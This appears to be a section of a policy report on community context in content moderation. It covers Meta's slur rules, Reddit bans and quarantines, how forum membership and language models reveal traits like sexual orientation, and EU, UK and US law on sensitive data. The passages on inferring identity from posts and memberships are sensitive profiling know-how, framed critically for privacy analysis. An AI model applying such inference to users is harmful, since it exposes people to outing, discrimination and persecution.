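A single standard can still account for what words mean in different places. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits slurs worldwide but keeps separate lists of them for different markets. It also allows people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way, if their intent is clear. The Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, has ruled on several cases in which Meta failed to apply this exception properly.

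The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer Arab culture that posted pictures of words used against effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said the aim was to reclaim them. Users reported the post three times, and its author appealed twice. Three of the five moderators who reviewed it decided that it broke the rule against slurs. Meta eventually restored the post because an employee happened to flag it for further review.

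The Board ruled that the removal was a clear error. It treated the caption and the rest of the context as evidence that the post fell under an exception that already applied to everyone, without exempting the account from Meta's rule or asking whether followers approved of the words. A moderation model could use a support forum's description in the same way.

All five moderators spoke fluent Arabic, so knowing the language was not enough to prevent the errors. Meta couldn't explain them because its moderators don't record their reasons. The Board suspected that the guidance was inadequate, partly because Meta provided it only in English, and recommended translating it.

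Local context can also count against a post. In an earlier case, *South Africa Slurs*, the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post containing a racial slur, citing the harm the word does in a country still dealing with the legacy of apartheid.

Even a list made for one region can go out of date. In January 2024, Meta listed a word from Kenya as a slur against the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. Many Kenyans were by then using it for anyone who follows a politician blindly. An automated system removed a comment that used the word about a politician's supporters, and a moderator rejected the author's appeal. Meta restored the comment five months after its author posted it, and only because the Oversight Board had asked about the word. In its decision, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Board again told Meta to consult the people affected when it audits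 its lists.

These problems continue. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts that Meta removed and then restored after the Board raised them. One showed a Black rapper and a white rapper trading slurs in a rap battle that the user called friendly. Another was an affectionate greeting to a friend in Ecuador. The cases show that a sensible exception in a global rule achieves little if the moderator or model applying it misses the context, though they don't show how common such errors are, because the Board selects its cases.

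### What bans and quarantines do

A platform can also act against a whole community by banning it, which closes it. Reddit can instead quarantine a community, which leaves it open but removes it from search results and recommendations and makes visitors click through a warning to enter.

*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied the quarantines of TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, and The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump supporters where racist posts were common. It compared the six months before and after each quarantine, using other forums as controls. The number of new members fell by 79.5% in TheRedPill and 58% in The_Donald, but existing members' use of misogynistic or racist language hardly changed. The study measured that language with word lists, which would miss coded insults.

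In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 forums. Cima, Tessa and colleagues followed about 16,500 regular commenters from 15 of the largest in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). Over the next seven months, 15.6% of them stopped commenting anywhere on Reddit, compared with about 2% of a comparison group from three large forums that stayed open. Commenters from the banned forums who stayed on Reddit became about 4% less toxic on average, but 5% of them became much more toxic, with their scores rising by more than two thirds of the group's average.

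Members of a banned community may continue elsewhere. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, found that in the 90 days after Reddit banned a forum that ridiculed fat people, activity in the matching community on Voat, an alternative to Reddit, rose from 180 interactions to 46,750. Ahmed couldn't match accounts across the two sites, so this doesn't show how many members moved. Ahmed also cites research on The_Donald and a forum for "incels" (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate), which found that both lost participants when they moved to their own websites, but that some of the content may have become more extreme. But *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that after Reddit banned two anti-feminist forums, more of their members began posting in a forum that helps people leave such movements.

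The public broadly accepts these measures. In May 2023, Jhaver asked 1,023 US adults what platforms should do about communities that frequently contain three kinds of content (*Bans vs. Warning Labels*, 2024).

| Content | Prefer a ban | Prefer a warning label |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45.1% | 44.1% |
| Violent content | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| Sexually explicit content | 28.8% | 61.8% |

About one in ten wanted neither. Of the 434 people who explained their answers in enough detail to analyse, 79 wanted platforms to judge case by case or make the penalty fit the offence. The survey described the communities as frequently breaking the rules, so it doesn't show how people would react if the platform had misjudged a community. It also didn't seek the views of members of communities that platforms had punished.

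A ban treats every member alike. If 50 of the mocking forum's 1,000 members write all its abuse, a ban also takes the forum away from the other 950, including the gay man who answers back and the researcher who only reads. Closing it could still be justified, even though most members wrote no abuse, if its moderators refuse to enforce the floor and new attacks appear faster than the platform can remove them. Removing the phone numbers from the blood donation group would have been milder than deleting it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues present quarantines as part of a system of graduated sanctions, in which a platform tries milder penalties before a ban.

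### Judging a message, a forum or a person

If a model uses the forum to interpret a message and gets it wrong, the author loses one post. Classifying the whole forum as abusive affects everything its members post there, and classifying the members as abusive can also affect what they post elsewhere. One of Shahid and Vashistha's participants helped run a page that supported feminism and condemned violence between religious groups. He said that when conservative users reported the page's posts, Facebook restricted the personal accounts of all its administrators.

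Each use needs different evidence. To interpret a message, a model needs data on what the words usually mean in that forum. To classify a forum, a platform needs to know how much abuse it contains and what its moderators do about it. To classify a person, the platform needs to know what that person has done, and membership of a bad forum is poor evidence of that.

In Cima and colleagues' data, membership in a banned forum was a poor guide to how toxic someone was elsewhere on Reddit. Before the 2020 ban, members who later stayed on Reddit had an average toxicity score of 0.147 in other forums, on a scale from 0 to 1. Members who later left averaged 0.167, and the comparison group averaged 0.120. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.083 for the members who stayed and 0.067 for the comparison group. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen member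 who stayed would be more toxic than a randomly chosen comparison user only about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The scores came from a text-only model and excluded what members wrote inside the banned forums, where they may have behaved worse. But a system that flagged people elsewhere because they had belonged to one of these forums would often pick someone no more toxic than other users.

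A person's history can still help a model read an ambiguous message. If a regular of the mocking forum posts about "florists" under a photograph of the meet-up, his earlier posts can show that he means gay men. Those posts have no bearing on the decision when he asks a gardening forum how to prune roses.

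## What does community information reveal about people, and what does the law allow?

A moderation system has to keep a man's earlier posts and link them to his account before it can use them to work out what he means by "florists". The platform's staff, a hacker or a government can use the same records to learn things about him that have nothing to do with moderation. How much they learn depends largely on which kind of community context the system uses.

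### From public rules to a guess about identity

The table ranks the kinds of context from least to most revealing.

| Context | What it reveals about the author | Whom else it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's rules and description | Nothing | Nobody |
| Forum's name, attached to a message | That he posts there | Nobody |
| Surrounding conversation | What he was replying to | Other people in the thread |
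| Past removals | What moderators once deleted | Anyone the deleted messages discuss |
| Profile text | What he chose to write about himself | Sometimes a partner or employer |
| Posting history | Years of interests, habits and opinions | People he has talked to or about |
| Contacts | His social circle | Everyone in it |
| Inferred group membership | A direct claim about who he is, right or wrong | Nobody, unless the system also labels his contacts |

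The order is only approximate. "Music lover" in a profile reveals less than the name of a forum for people with HIV.

Contacts come after posting history because people control what they post but not who follows them. Even if a man has never mentioned his sexuality, his contacts can suggest it if forty of his friends have mentioned theirs. Inferred membership comes last, even though the system computes it from the other items, because staff can search or copy a label in seconds, whereas someone has to read a posting history to learn anything from it. The person labeled also usually doesn't know the label exists, so he can't correct it.

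Mishra and colleagues also find that profiles become more specific as systems move from hand-picked traits to social networks. They warn that even publishing the models trained on such profiles could expose people.

### How membership becomes a proxy

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 40,000 belong to gay men. 2% of these men, or 800 people, join the support forum. So do 0.02% of everyone else, which adds 192 relatives, friends, researchers and hostile visitors. An account picked at random has a 4% chance of belonging to a gay man, but an account in the support forum has an 81% chance (800 out of 992). The other 19% of members are exposed too, since an employer or police officer who sees their membership will probably assume they are gay.

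The same reasoning applies to a forum for people with depression, a forum for people leaving a strict church, or the chat server of a political party's youth wing. Membership is a proxy for a person's health, religion or politics, which many people disclose selectively.

Membership in a forum can suggest a personal trait even when the forum's name doesn't mention it. Kurrek and colleagues used the activity of 12.2 million commenters to build forum embeddings based only on which forums share members, not on what anyone wrote. Forums for gay, Black and trans people still formed separate groups. If a hiking forum shared many members with several gay forums, its embedding would be close to theirs, and anyone with the embeddings could guess at the hikers' sexuality even though the forum's name and rules don't reveal it.

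These embeddings describe forums, not individuals, but an operator with the underlying membership lists could easily take the next step. If someone is active in n forums with embeddings S₁ to Sₙ, their average describes that person:

u = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

Kurrek and colleagues didn't do this. The result would also be unreliable for some people, because the researchers counted anyone with ten comments in a forum as active there, including people who came to argue.

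In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict traits such as sexual orientation. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model picked out the gay man 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages that were explicitly about being gay, so the model mostly relied on less obvious interests.

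For an uncommon trait, 88% is less accurate than it sounds. It corresponds roughly to a classifier that correctly classifies 80% of gay men and 80% of everyone else. On the platform with a million accounts, that classifier would correctly label 32,000 men as gay and wrongly label 192,000 other people as gay men, so only one in seven of those labels would be right. Membership of the support forum is much stronger evidence, but it covers far fewer people.

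Language models can guess personal traits from ordinary text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. It could use clues a keyword filter would miss. For example, a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" points to Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left lane. The researchers estimated that the model cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers.

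The study's eight traits did not include sexual orientation or religion. The answers it counted as correct came from people who had read the same comments, not from the commenters themselves, so it shows that a model can replace a patient human investigator, but not that it can infer what one would miss. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this kind of work has become much cheaper since 2023.

Some moderation research makes these guesses deliberately. Tedeschini and Fasulo write that the labels behind their LGBTQ+ affiliation encoder weren't meant to infer a protected attribute, but they prompted a language model to infer exactly that. They limited the harm by using its answers only to train the encoder and not reporting results for individual users. In a live system, the encoder would still compute a row of numbers for every author that largely reproduces those answers, which is a guess about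 the author's sexual orientation even though the numbers are unlabeled.

### A biography written for friends

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can explain what is wrong with such uses, even when the information isn't secret. The theory, which she set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later in a book, holds that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Patients who tell a doctor about an illness expect the doctor to share it with a specialist, but not with their employer.

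The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on (the "transmission principle"). Changing any of these can break the norm. Suppose a member of the support forum writes "Gay, Leeds, terrible cook" in his profile.

| Part of the flow | When a friend reads it | When a moderation system reads it |
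|---|---|---|
| Subject | The member | The member |
| Sender | The member | The platform |
| Recipient | People he talks to in the forum | A model, and perhaps the company that runs it |
| Information | A line about himself | A score for group membership |
| Terms | Read it to get to know him | Use it to decide which of his words stay up |

Four of the five have changed, even though the biography is the same and he put it there himself. For Nissenbaum, this is a reason to object to the new use, but not a decisive one. The next step is to ask whether the new flow serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old one did.

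There is a reasonable argument for letting a moderation system read the member's biography. He wrote it so that people would understand him, and a system that reads it might leave his friendly use of the f-slur alone, which some members would welcome. The argument is weaker if the system stores its guess about him, uses it in other forums, or reads the biographies of people whose messages nobody has questioned. It fails if the platform also uses the guess to choose advertisements, because that does nothing for the forum.

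Critics can reply that the theory relies too much on existing expectations. A platform that has profiled people for ten years could claim that everyone now expects it. Members also disagree about what is appropriate, as they do about the f-slur. The five-part description is still useful because it requires designers to state who will receive the biography and on what terms. They can say "the data is public" without stating either.

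### How the information gets out

Leaks are the most obvious route to harm. A blackmailer would need time to search a stolen copy of the support forum's messages, but a stolen table with a column for inferred orientation would provide a ready-made list of targets, including people the system had wrongly labelled as gay.

Staff can also misuse their access. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. The case concerned access to the account information of people who criticised the Saudi government. Moderators need some access to do their jobs, and each time a person reviews an appeal, someone else can see the author's history.

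Many platforms send messages to outside vendors, which then hold the context too. In October 2025, Discord reported that an attack on a customer service vendor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The vendor had used the photographs to review users' appeals of moderation decisions about their age.

Just using a service can reveal something sensitive about a person. Norway's data protection authority fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers, partly because being on Grindr strongly suggests that someone belongs to a sexual minority. In 2026, netzpolitik.org reported on its *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive Grindr data.

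Governments can demand whatever a platform keeps. Human Rights Watch has documented security forces in the Middle East and North Africa using dating apps and searches of people's phones to find and prosecute gay people. Letting communities moderate themselves does not remove this risk. In the Global Network Initiative's *Exploring Human Rights Due Diligence in Community Moderation Models* (2025), companies and rights groups raised concerns about how government demands could affect the autonomy and privacy of people who take part in community moderation. A platform can't hand over an inferred label it never created, but a government can still order it to hand over the posts.

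A system's decisions can also reveal how it has classified people. If a platform lets only gay men use the f-slur, anyone who knows the rule can look at which posts stay up and learn how the system has classified their authors. A notice that a post was removed because its author "does not appear to belong to this community" reveals the classification more directly, both to him and to anyone who sees the notice on a shared device, such as his wife.

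The last route requires no disclosure, because people who think a system is studying them may say less. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US surveillance. The study concerns reading under government surveillance, so it's only indirect evidence about posting in a moderated forum. But if people in the support forum held back, the loss would be serious, because those with the most to fear from exposure may also need advice most.

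### Public posts and private audits

A platform could reply that much of this information is already public. Anyone can open a public forum, read a biography and guess, as moderators do every day when they check an account's history.

The reply is strongest for single facts that are easy to find and relevant to the decision, and weaker for collections of facts. A neighbour could read one post, but wouldn't read eight years of posts from a million accounts and write down a probable orientation for each. Automation makes that easy. Many forums and profiles are also open only to members.

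Strict privacy can hide discrimination. To find out whether a system wrongly removes more posts by gay men than by other people, an auditor has to know which authors are gay men. A platform that refuses to hold such information can't check this for its own users, and may sincerely believe that its model treats everyone alike.

Guesses about authors' sexual orientation are a poor substitute for real data when auditing a moderation system for bias. Suppose the system wrongly flags 10% of gay men's acceptable posts and 5% of everyone else's. The auditor labels authors with the classifier described above, which correctly classifies 80% of each group. Only one in seven of the people it labels as gay really is, so the audit finds a false positive rate of 5.7% for the "gay" group and 5.05% for the rest (assuming the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the system's). Even after profiling a million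 people, the audit would show a gap of less than 0.7 percentage points, when the real gap is 5.

Volunteers who state their own orientation would provide better labels with far less intrusion, although they may differ from people who don't volunteer. An auditor can answer some questions without any sensitive data. For example, the HateCheck sentences that Wang and Song used can test whether a model treats statements about gay people differently from the same statements about others, but not whether it treats posts written by gay people differently.

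### When a forum's name counts as sensitive data

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which this report calls "sensitive data", unless an exception applies. The list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, covers race and ethnicity, politics, religion and philosophical belief, union membership, health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometrics that identify a person.

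In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, such as sexual orientation, counts as processing sensitive data. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required people in charge of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. An official website published the declarations, which included the name of a spouse or partner. Names aren't on the list of sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR, but readers can infer something about a man's sexual orientation if his spouse is named Jonas.

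A second ruling, Case C-252/21 (2023), is closer to moderation. It concerned how Meta linked people's Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. The German court that referred the case gave gay dating sites, political parties' websites and health websites as examples. The Court of Justice held that linking such visits to a person can count as processing sensitive data, even if the information is incorrect or the company didn't want to learn it. If a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data.

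On this reading, a moderation system probably processes sensitive data whenever it links a known account to the support forum. The mother of a gay man gets the same protection as her son. A long posting history will nearly always contain at least one sensitive item. A platform that used an affiliation encoder wouldn't avoid the rules on sensitive data by calling the encoder's output a "signal" or leaving it as unlabelled numbers.

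The Court has consistently preferred the broad reading, so a designer who relies on a narrower one is taking a legal risk. Lawyers can object that the broad reading goes too far, because almost any data can suggest something about health or religion, and if everything is sensitive, the category no longer helps identify the worst risks.

Article 9's exceptions decide what a platform can do in practice. Three matter most here.

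- Explicit consent. A platform could ask members whether it may use their biographies to interpret reclaimed slurs. The consent has to be specific and freely given, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough, and a member who refuses must still be able to take part.
- Data that a person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court set a high standard: people must have clearly chosen to make the information available to the general public, for example through settings they understood. An open post that begins "As a gay man" could qualify, but a biography visible only to members probably doesn't. The exception also covers only what the person disclosed, and not necessarily what a model infers from it.
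- Substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. A platform can't simply declare its own moderation to be in the public interest.

Another exception lets non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim process data about their own members. A church could use it for its forum. An LGBTQ support group would have to argue that its aim is political or philosophical, because the exception doesn't mention sexual orientation.

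The people who run a forum may share legal responsibility with the platform for processing members' data. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing visitors' data, partly because the administrator helped set the criteria for the page's audience statistics. Volunteers who turn on a filter that reads members' histories could also be jointly responsible.

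### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the result. If the decision relies on sensitive data, the platform also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

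Removing one message will rarely affect someone significantly, but banning a person from the only place where he can talk openly might, and so might restricting an account that someone depends on for work. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had violated Article 22 of the GDPR when it automatically limited the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić used professionally. The Court of Justice had already held in a 2023 credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A moderator who approves whatever the model recommends may therefore not count as human involvement.

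The legal requirements depend on both the information a model uses and the action it takes. Article 22 is unlikely to apply to a model that reads a forum's rules and hides one comment. But a model that infers religion from someone's contacts and bans the account without human review would need explicit consent or a specific law allowing it, and platforms are unlikely to get that consent from the people they ban.

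### What the UK regulator advises

The UK kept the GDPR in amended form after leaving the EU. In 2024 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Content moderation and data protection*, one of the few official documents that address this subject directly. The guidance tells services to use no more personal information than they need. The content alone is often enough for an accurate decision, and in those cases services should not use other account information. But because moderation can depend heavily on context, the guidance allows a service to use someone's earlier posts, past violations or interactions if it can show that doing so is necessary and proportionate.

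This permits author context but requires the operator to justify it. The MultiPRIDE results would make biographies hard to justify, since most of the systems tested both with and without them did worse with them. A forum's name would be easier to justify because it reduced errors in several studies.

In its wider guidance, the regulator gives more weight to intention than the EU Court does. If an organisation deliberately infers a sensitive trait, or treats people differently because of the inference, the data is sensitive however uncertain the guess. A list of names isn't automatically sensitive just because someone could guess religion from it. Ordinary moderation might therefore be legally easier for a British support forum than for an EU one, but an affiliation encoder would involve sensitive data in both places.

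The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK version of Article 22. It gives companies more freedom to automate significant decisions, provided they inform the people affected, offer human review and let them object. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

### What platforms must explain and reconsider

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates moderation itself. It leaves the GDPR in force, so a design has to comply with both.

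Article 14 requires platforms to describe their moderation tools in their terms, including any automated ones, and to apply their restrictions in a diligent, objective and proportionate way that respects users' fundamental rights. It allows different forums to have different rules, but a system that secretly treats the mocking forum's regulars as suspects wherever they post would be hard to reconcile with it.

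When a provider removes a post or restricts an account for breaking the law or its terms, Article 17 requires it to give a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and any use of automation. This is straightforward for a decision based on the forum's written rule. For a decision based on inferred orientation, the provider must either reveal its guess or give a vague statement that may break the law. Article 17 doesn't forbid using inferred identity as an input, but it makes such a system difficult to operate without exposing people.

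Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, and qualified staff must supervise the platform's response rather than leave it to software alone. This protects the man whose reply in the mocking forum looked like a jeer, although someone will have to look at the context to understand what he meant. The smallest companies are exempt from Article 20 but not from Articles 14 and 17.

Article 34 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, how their systems, including moderation, could harm fundamental rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. These services therefore have to consider both whether their models discriminate against gay users and whether the profiles that might prevent that discrimination invade those users' privacy. The article doesn't specify which concern should take priority.

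The DSA prohibits platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data to target advertisements but has no matching rule for moderation, which leaves that question to the GDPR. It also defines content moderation as something that providers do, so it is less clear how far its moderation duties cover volunteers who enforce their own forum's rules, even though they make many of the decisions on a site like Reddit.

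### Sensitive data for finding bias

The EU's AI Act addresses the conflict between privacy and bias audits. Its original Article 10(5) let providers of "high-risk" AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Act's high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education and policing but not ordinary content moderation, so the permission didn't apply to moderation.

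The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and inserted Article 4a, which extends the permission to the providers and deployers of other AI systems. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built it. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Article 4a's wording is broad enough to cover moderation, though the article doesn't mention it and the regulation's own example is software that assesses applications for permits and licences. The bias must be likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and a model that repeatedly silences gay men could do the last two. The article gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A moderation model that learns from its own past removals is a clear example.

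The conditions are strict, and they shape what an audit can look like:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be good enough. A platform would have to use something like HateCheck first and collect users' orientation only for questions that test sentences can't answer.
- The platform must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and control and record who has access.
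- No other party may receive or access the data. This makes it hard to hand the labels to a university or an outside auditor, who might be more trusted than the platform.
- The platform must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Mondaq reports that a joint opinion by EU data protection authorities recommended allowing this use only where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is serious enough. The final text requires strict necessity and lists the kinds of harm that count.

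The permission covers finding and correcting bias, not everyday moderation, so a platform can't use it to keep a permanent record of who is gay and consult it whenever someone writes the f-slur. Separate thresholds for gay and straight users, which Lipton and colleagues' argument would support, might correct a bias, but the platform would need the labels for as long as the system ran, and Article 4a requires it to delete them.

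Article 4a also does not require audits. A platform that prefers not to know whether its model is biased can leave the permission unused, unless the DSA's risk assessment or discrimination law pushes it to check. The GDPR still applies to any audit, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

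Regulation 2026/1744 was one half of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The other half would amend the GDPR and isn't law.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, loosen Article 22 and add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. Under its draft, companies would still have to try to keep sensitive data out and remove any they found. The exception would therefore help a platform whose training messages happened to mention people's illnesses, but not one that set out to label its users.

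National governments resisted parts of this. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, where those governments meet, Latvia objected that a special exception for AI would undermine the principle that the GDPR applies to all technologies alike. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data.

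The Council of the EU agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would let companies use sensitive data to train AI models under safeguards. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks had been paused because its largest group was split. At the end of 2026, the old text of Articles 9 and 22 still applies.

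The definition of personal data matters for platforms that send messages to outside vendors. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reverse the codes. But removing usernames from public posts often won't exempt the vendor from the GDPR's rules, since the vendor could find the author by pasting the message into a search engine.

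Taken together, the European rules treat the main designs as follows.

| Design | Position in the EU at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add the forum's rules or description to the prompt | Permitted, with little added legal risk |
| Add the forum's name to a message | Permitted for most forums; needs an Article 9 exception if the forum reveals something sensitive |
| Train on past removals | Permitted with a legal basis, but removed messages can still contain sensitive data |
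| Read the author's biography or history | Burdened: the platform must show necessity and usually needs an Article 9 exception |
| Use the author's contacts | Heavily burdened, since the author can't consent for them |
| Infer orientation, religion or health for everyday decisions | Forbidden without explicit consent or another Article 9 exception |
| Use sensitive data to audit for bias | Permitted under Article 4a's conditions |
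| Reject appeals by software alone | Forbidden, except for the smallest companies |

### The United States

American law restricts moderation far less than European law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects services from most liability for removing material in good faith, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects many of a platform's choices about what to display. A platform can generally remove posts without giving reasons or offering an appeal. Because the United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, a platform can also give its model information about a post's author that would need an Article 9 exception in Europe.

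State laws fill some of the gap. California lets people limit how companies use sensitive information about them, such as their religion or sexual orientation, but only if the company handles it to infer personal characteristics. A forum's name used only to interpret a message might not be covered, but an affiliation encoder would be. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A model that guesses from someone's posts that they have depression could come under that law, even if they have never mentioned a diagnosis.

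## How can a system use community context with less harm?

Staying within the law doesn't prevent most of these harms. A US platform can legally give its model every member's contacts, and an EU platform can legally enforce a rule that suits only a forum's majority. But designers can choose which information the model gets, who writes its rules, and what the system does with the model's output.

### Rules and vocabulary instead of identities

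The simplest design puts the forum's rules and a short glossary of local words in the prompt, and leaves out everything about the author. For the support forum, the glossary could explain that members often call each other the f-slur affectionately. The platform then creates no new record of anyone's sexuality, and a man's contacts can't affect the model's decision, though the forum he posts in still can.

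A rule that only gay men may use the f-slur forces the model to guess who is gay. A better rule would let community members use the word for themselves and their friends, but not as an insult and not for anyone who has objected to it. A model can usually apply that rule from the message and the thread, and the rule also prohibits gay men from using the word to hurt each other. It fails when a hostile visitor writes exactly what a friend would write.

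Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how much detail a written policy needs. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave several models different amounts of Bluesky's policy, from a list of prohibited categories to the full text with reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Gemini caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's system made no false flags but caught only 12% of the violations.

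Fewer than 30 of the 1,000 random posts were violations, so a few different answers would change these scores noticeably. The experiment is fairly good evidence that written exceptions reduce false positives, but only indirect evidence about a forum's own rules, because the policy applied to the whole platform.

A model may also ignore a rule. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on one set of posts, neither model ever cited about 40% of the policy's 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that models are also sensitive to small changes in a policy's wording. Larger models may be less sensitive. *The Gray Area* (2026) tried eleven prompt templates on models that received a forum's name, description and rules, and found that the choice of template mattered less for larger models.

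Past decisions can replace some of the rules. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, the best method of showing Gemini earlier cases scored 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy, but it cost about three times as much. With models that anyone can download, it took more than six times as long. A model can learn unwritten local vocabulary from earlier cases, but the platform has to keep the removed messages.

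Either way, the operator needs a model that follows the policy it receives. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose, and Neumann and colleagues note that it also explains its decisions. Not all specialised safety models work this way. On the random Bluesky posts, Meta's Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the whole policy didn't close the gap. The open general-purpose model Gemma 4 reached 0.52 and processed about 49 posts a minute. A forum that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to send members' messages to a vendor.

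### Communities that write their own policy

A platform can let a community write its own rules, since whoever writes the rules decides whose norms the model enforces. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe how Jigsaw and a consultancy studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and three other platforms, and spoke to 26 moderators and 13 members. The moderators treated rules as flexible. One forum banned self-promotion except on "Promo Friday". A group that discusses UFOs had a separate channel with looser rules, where members could argue without disturbing everyone else.

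Jigsaw then built a prototype that lets moderators describe their guidelines in ordinary language and scores comments against the description. Interviews can show what moderators need from such a tool, but not how accurate it is.

Members need to see what a new rule would do before they adopt it. Reddit's Rules Hub already lets moderators try a rule on old posts, and a forum could share the results with all its members. Suppose trans members of the support forum propose the exception for people who have objected to the f-slur. A trial on last month's messages might list 30 posts that would be removed, and members could debate those posts instead of free speech in general.

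This takes volunteers' time, and it doesn't stop a majority from writing rules that suit itself. Neumann and colleagues warn that moderators who no longer apply the rules themselves lose expertise and may start to reword the rules to suit the model instead of the members. They also warn that some moderators may keep the prompt secret so that abusers can't work around it, which leaves members unable to challenge it. A forum could limit the damage by publishing its rules and having moderators decide a random sample of cases without the model.

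A small forum may have nobody with the time to write a detailed policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, built a system that searches the web and drafts a policy from a short human description. In several areas, models did about as well with these drafts as with policies written by experts. For reclaimed slurs, though, a web search would mostly find other communities' norms, so members would have to revise the draft heavily.

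### A small model for each community

A platform can also train a separate model on each forum's past decisions. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 15 large Reddit forums, using 8,000 comments from each. The best small model matched moderators' decisions about 78% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, which was given each forum's rules but not trained on its decisions. The small model also flagged about 78% of the comments moderators had removed, while GPT-4o flagged 45%.

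The large models made fewer false accusations, however. The most precise of them had precision about 8 percentage points higher. In ChangeMyView, a debating forum, the small models often flagged short, harmless replies such as "Very succinctly stated". All of these models are old, and current large models may have closed the gap.

A forum with its own model also controls when that model changes. Zhan and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart and found that the newer one failed to flag 2,166 comments that the older one had correctly flagged.

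The main problem is data, because a new forum doesn't have 8,000 labelled comments. A model trained on past removals also repeats the moderators' mistakes, and Zhan and colleagues warn that moderators could deliberately train one to silence a faction.

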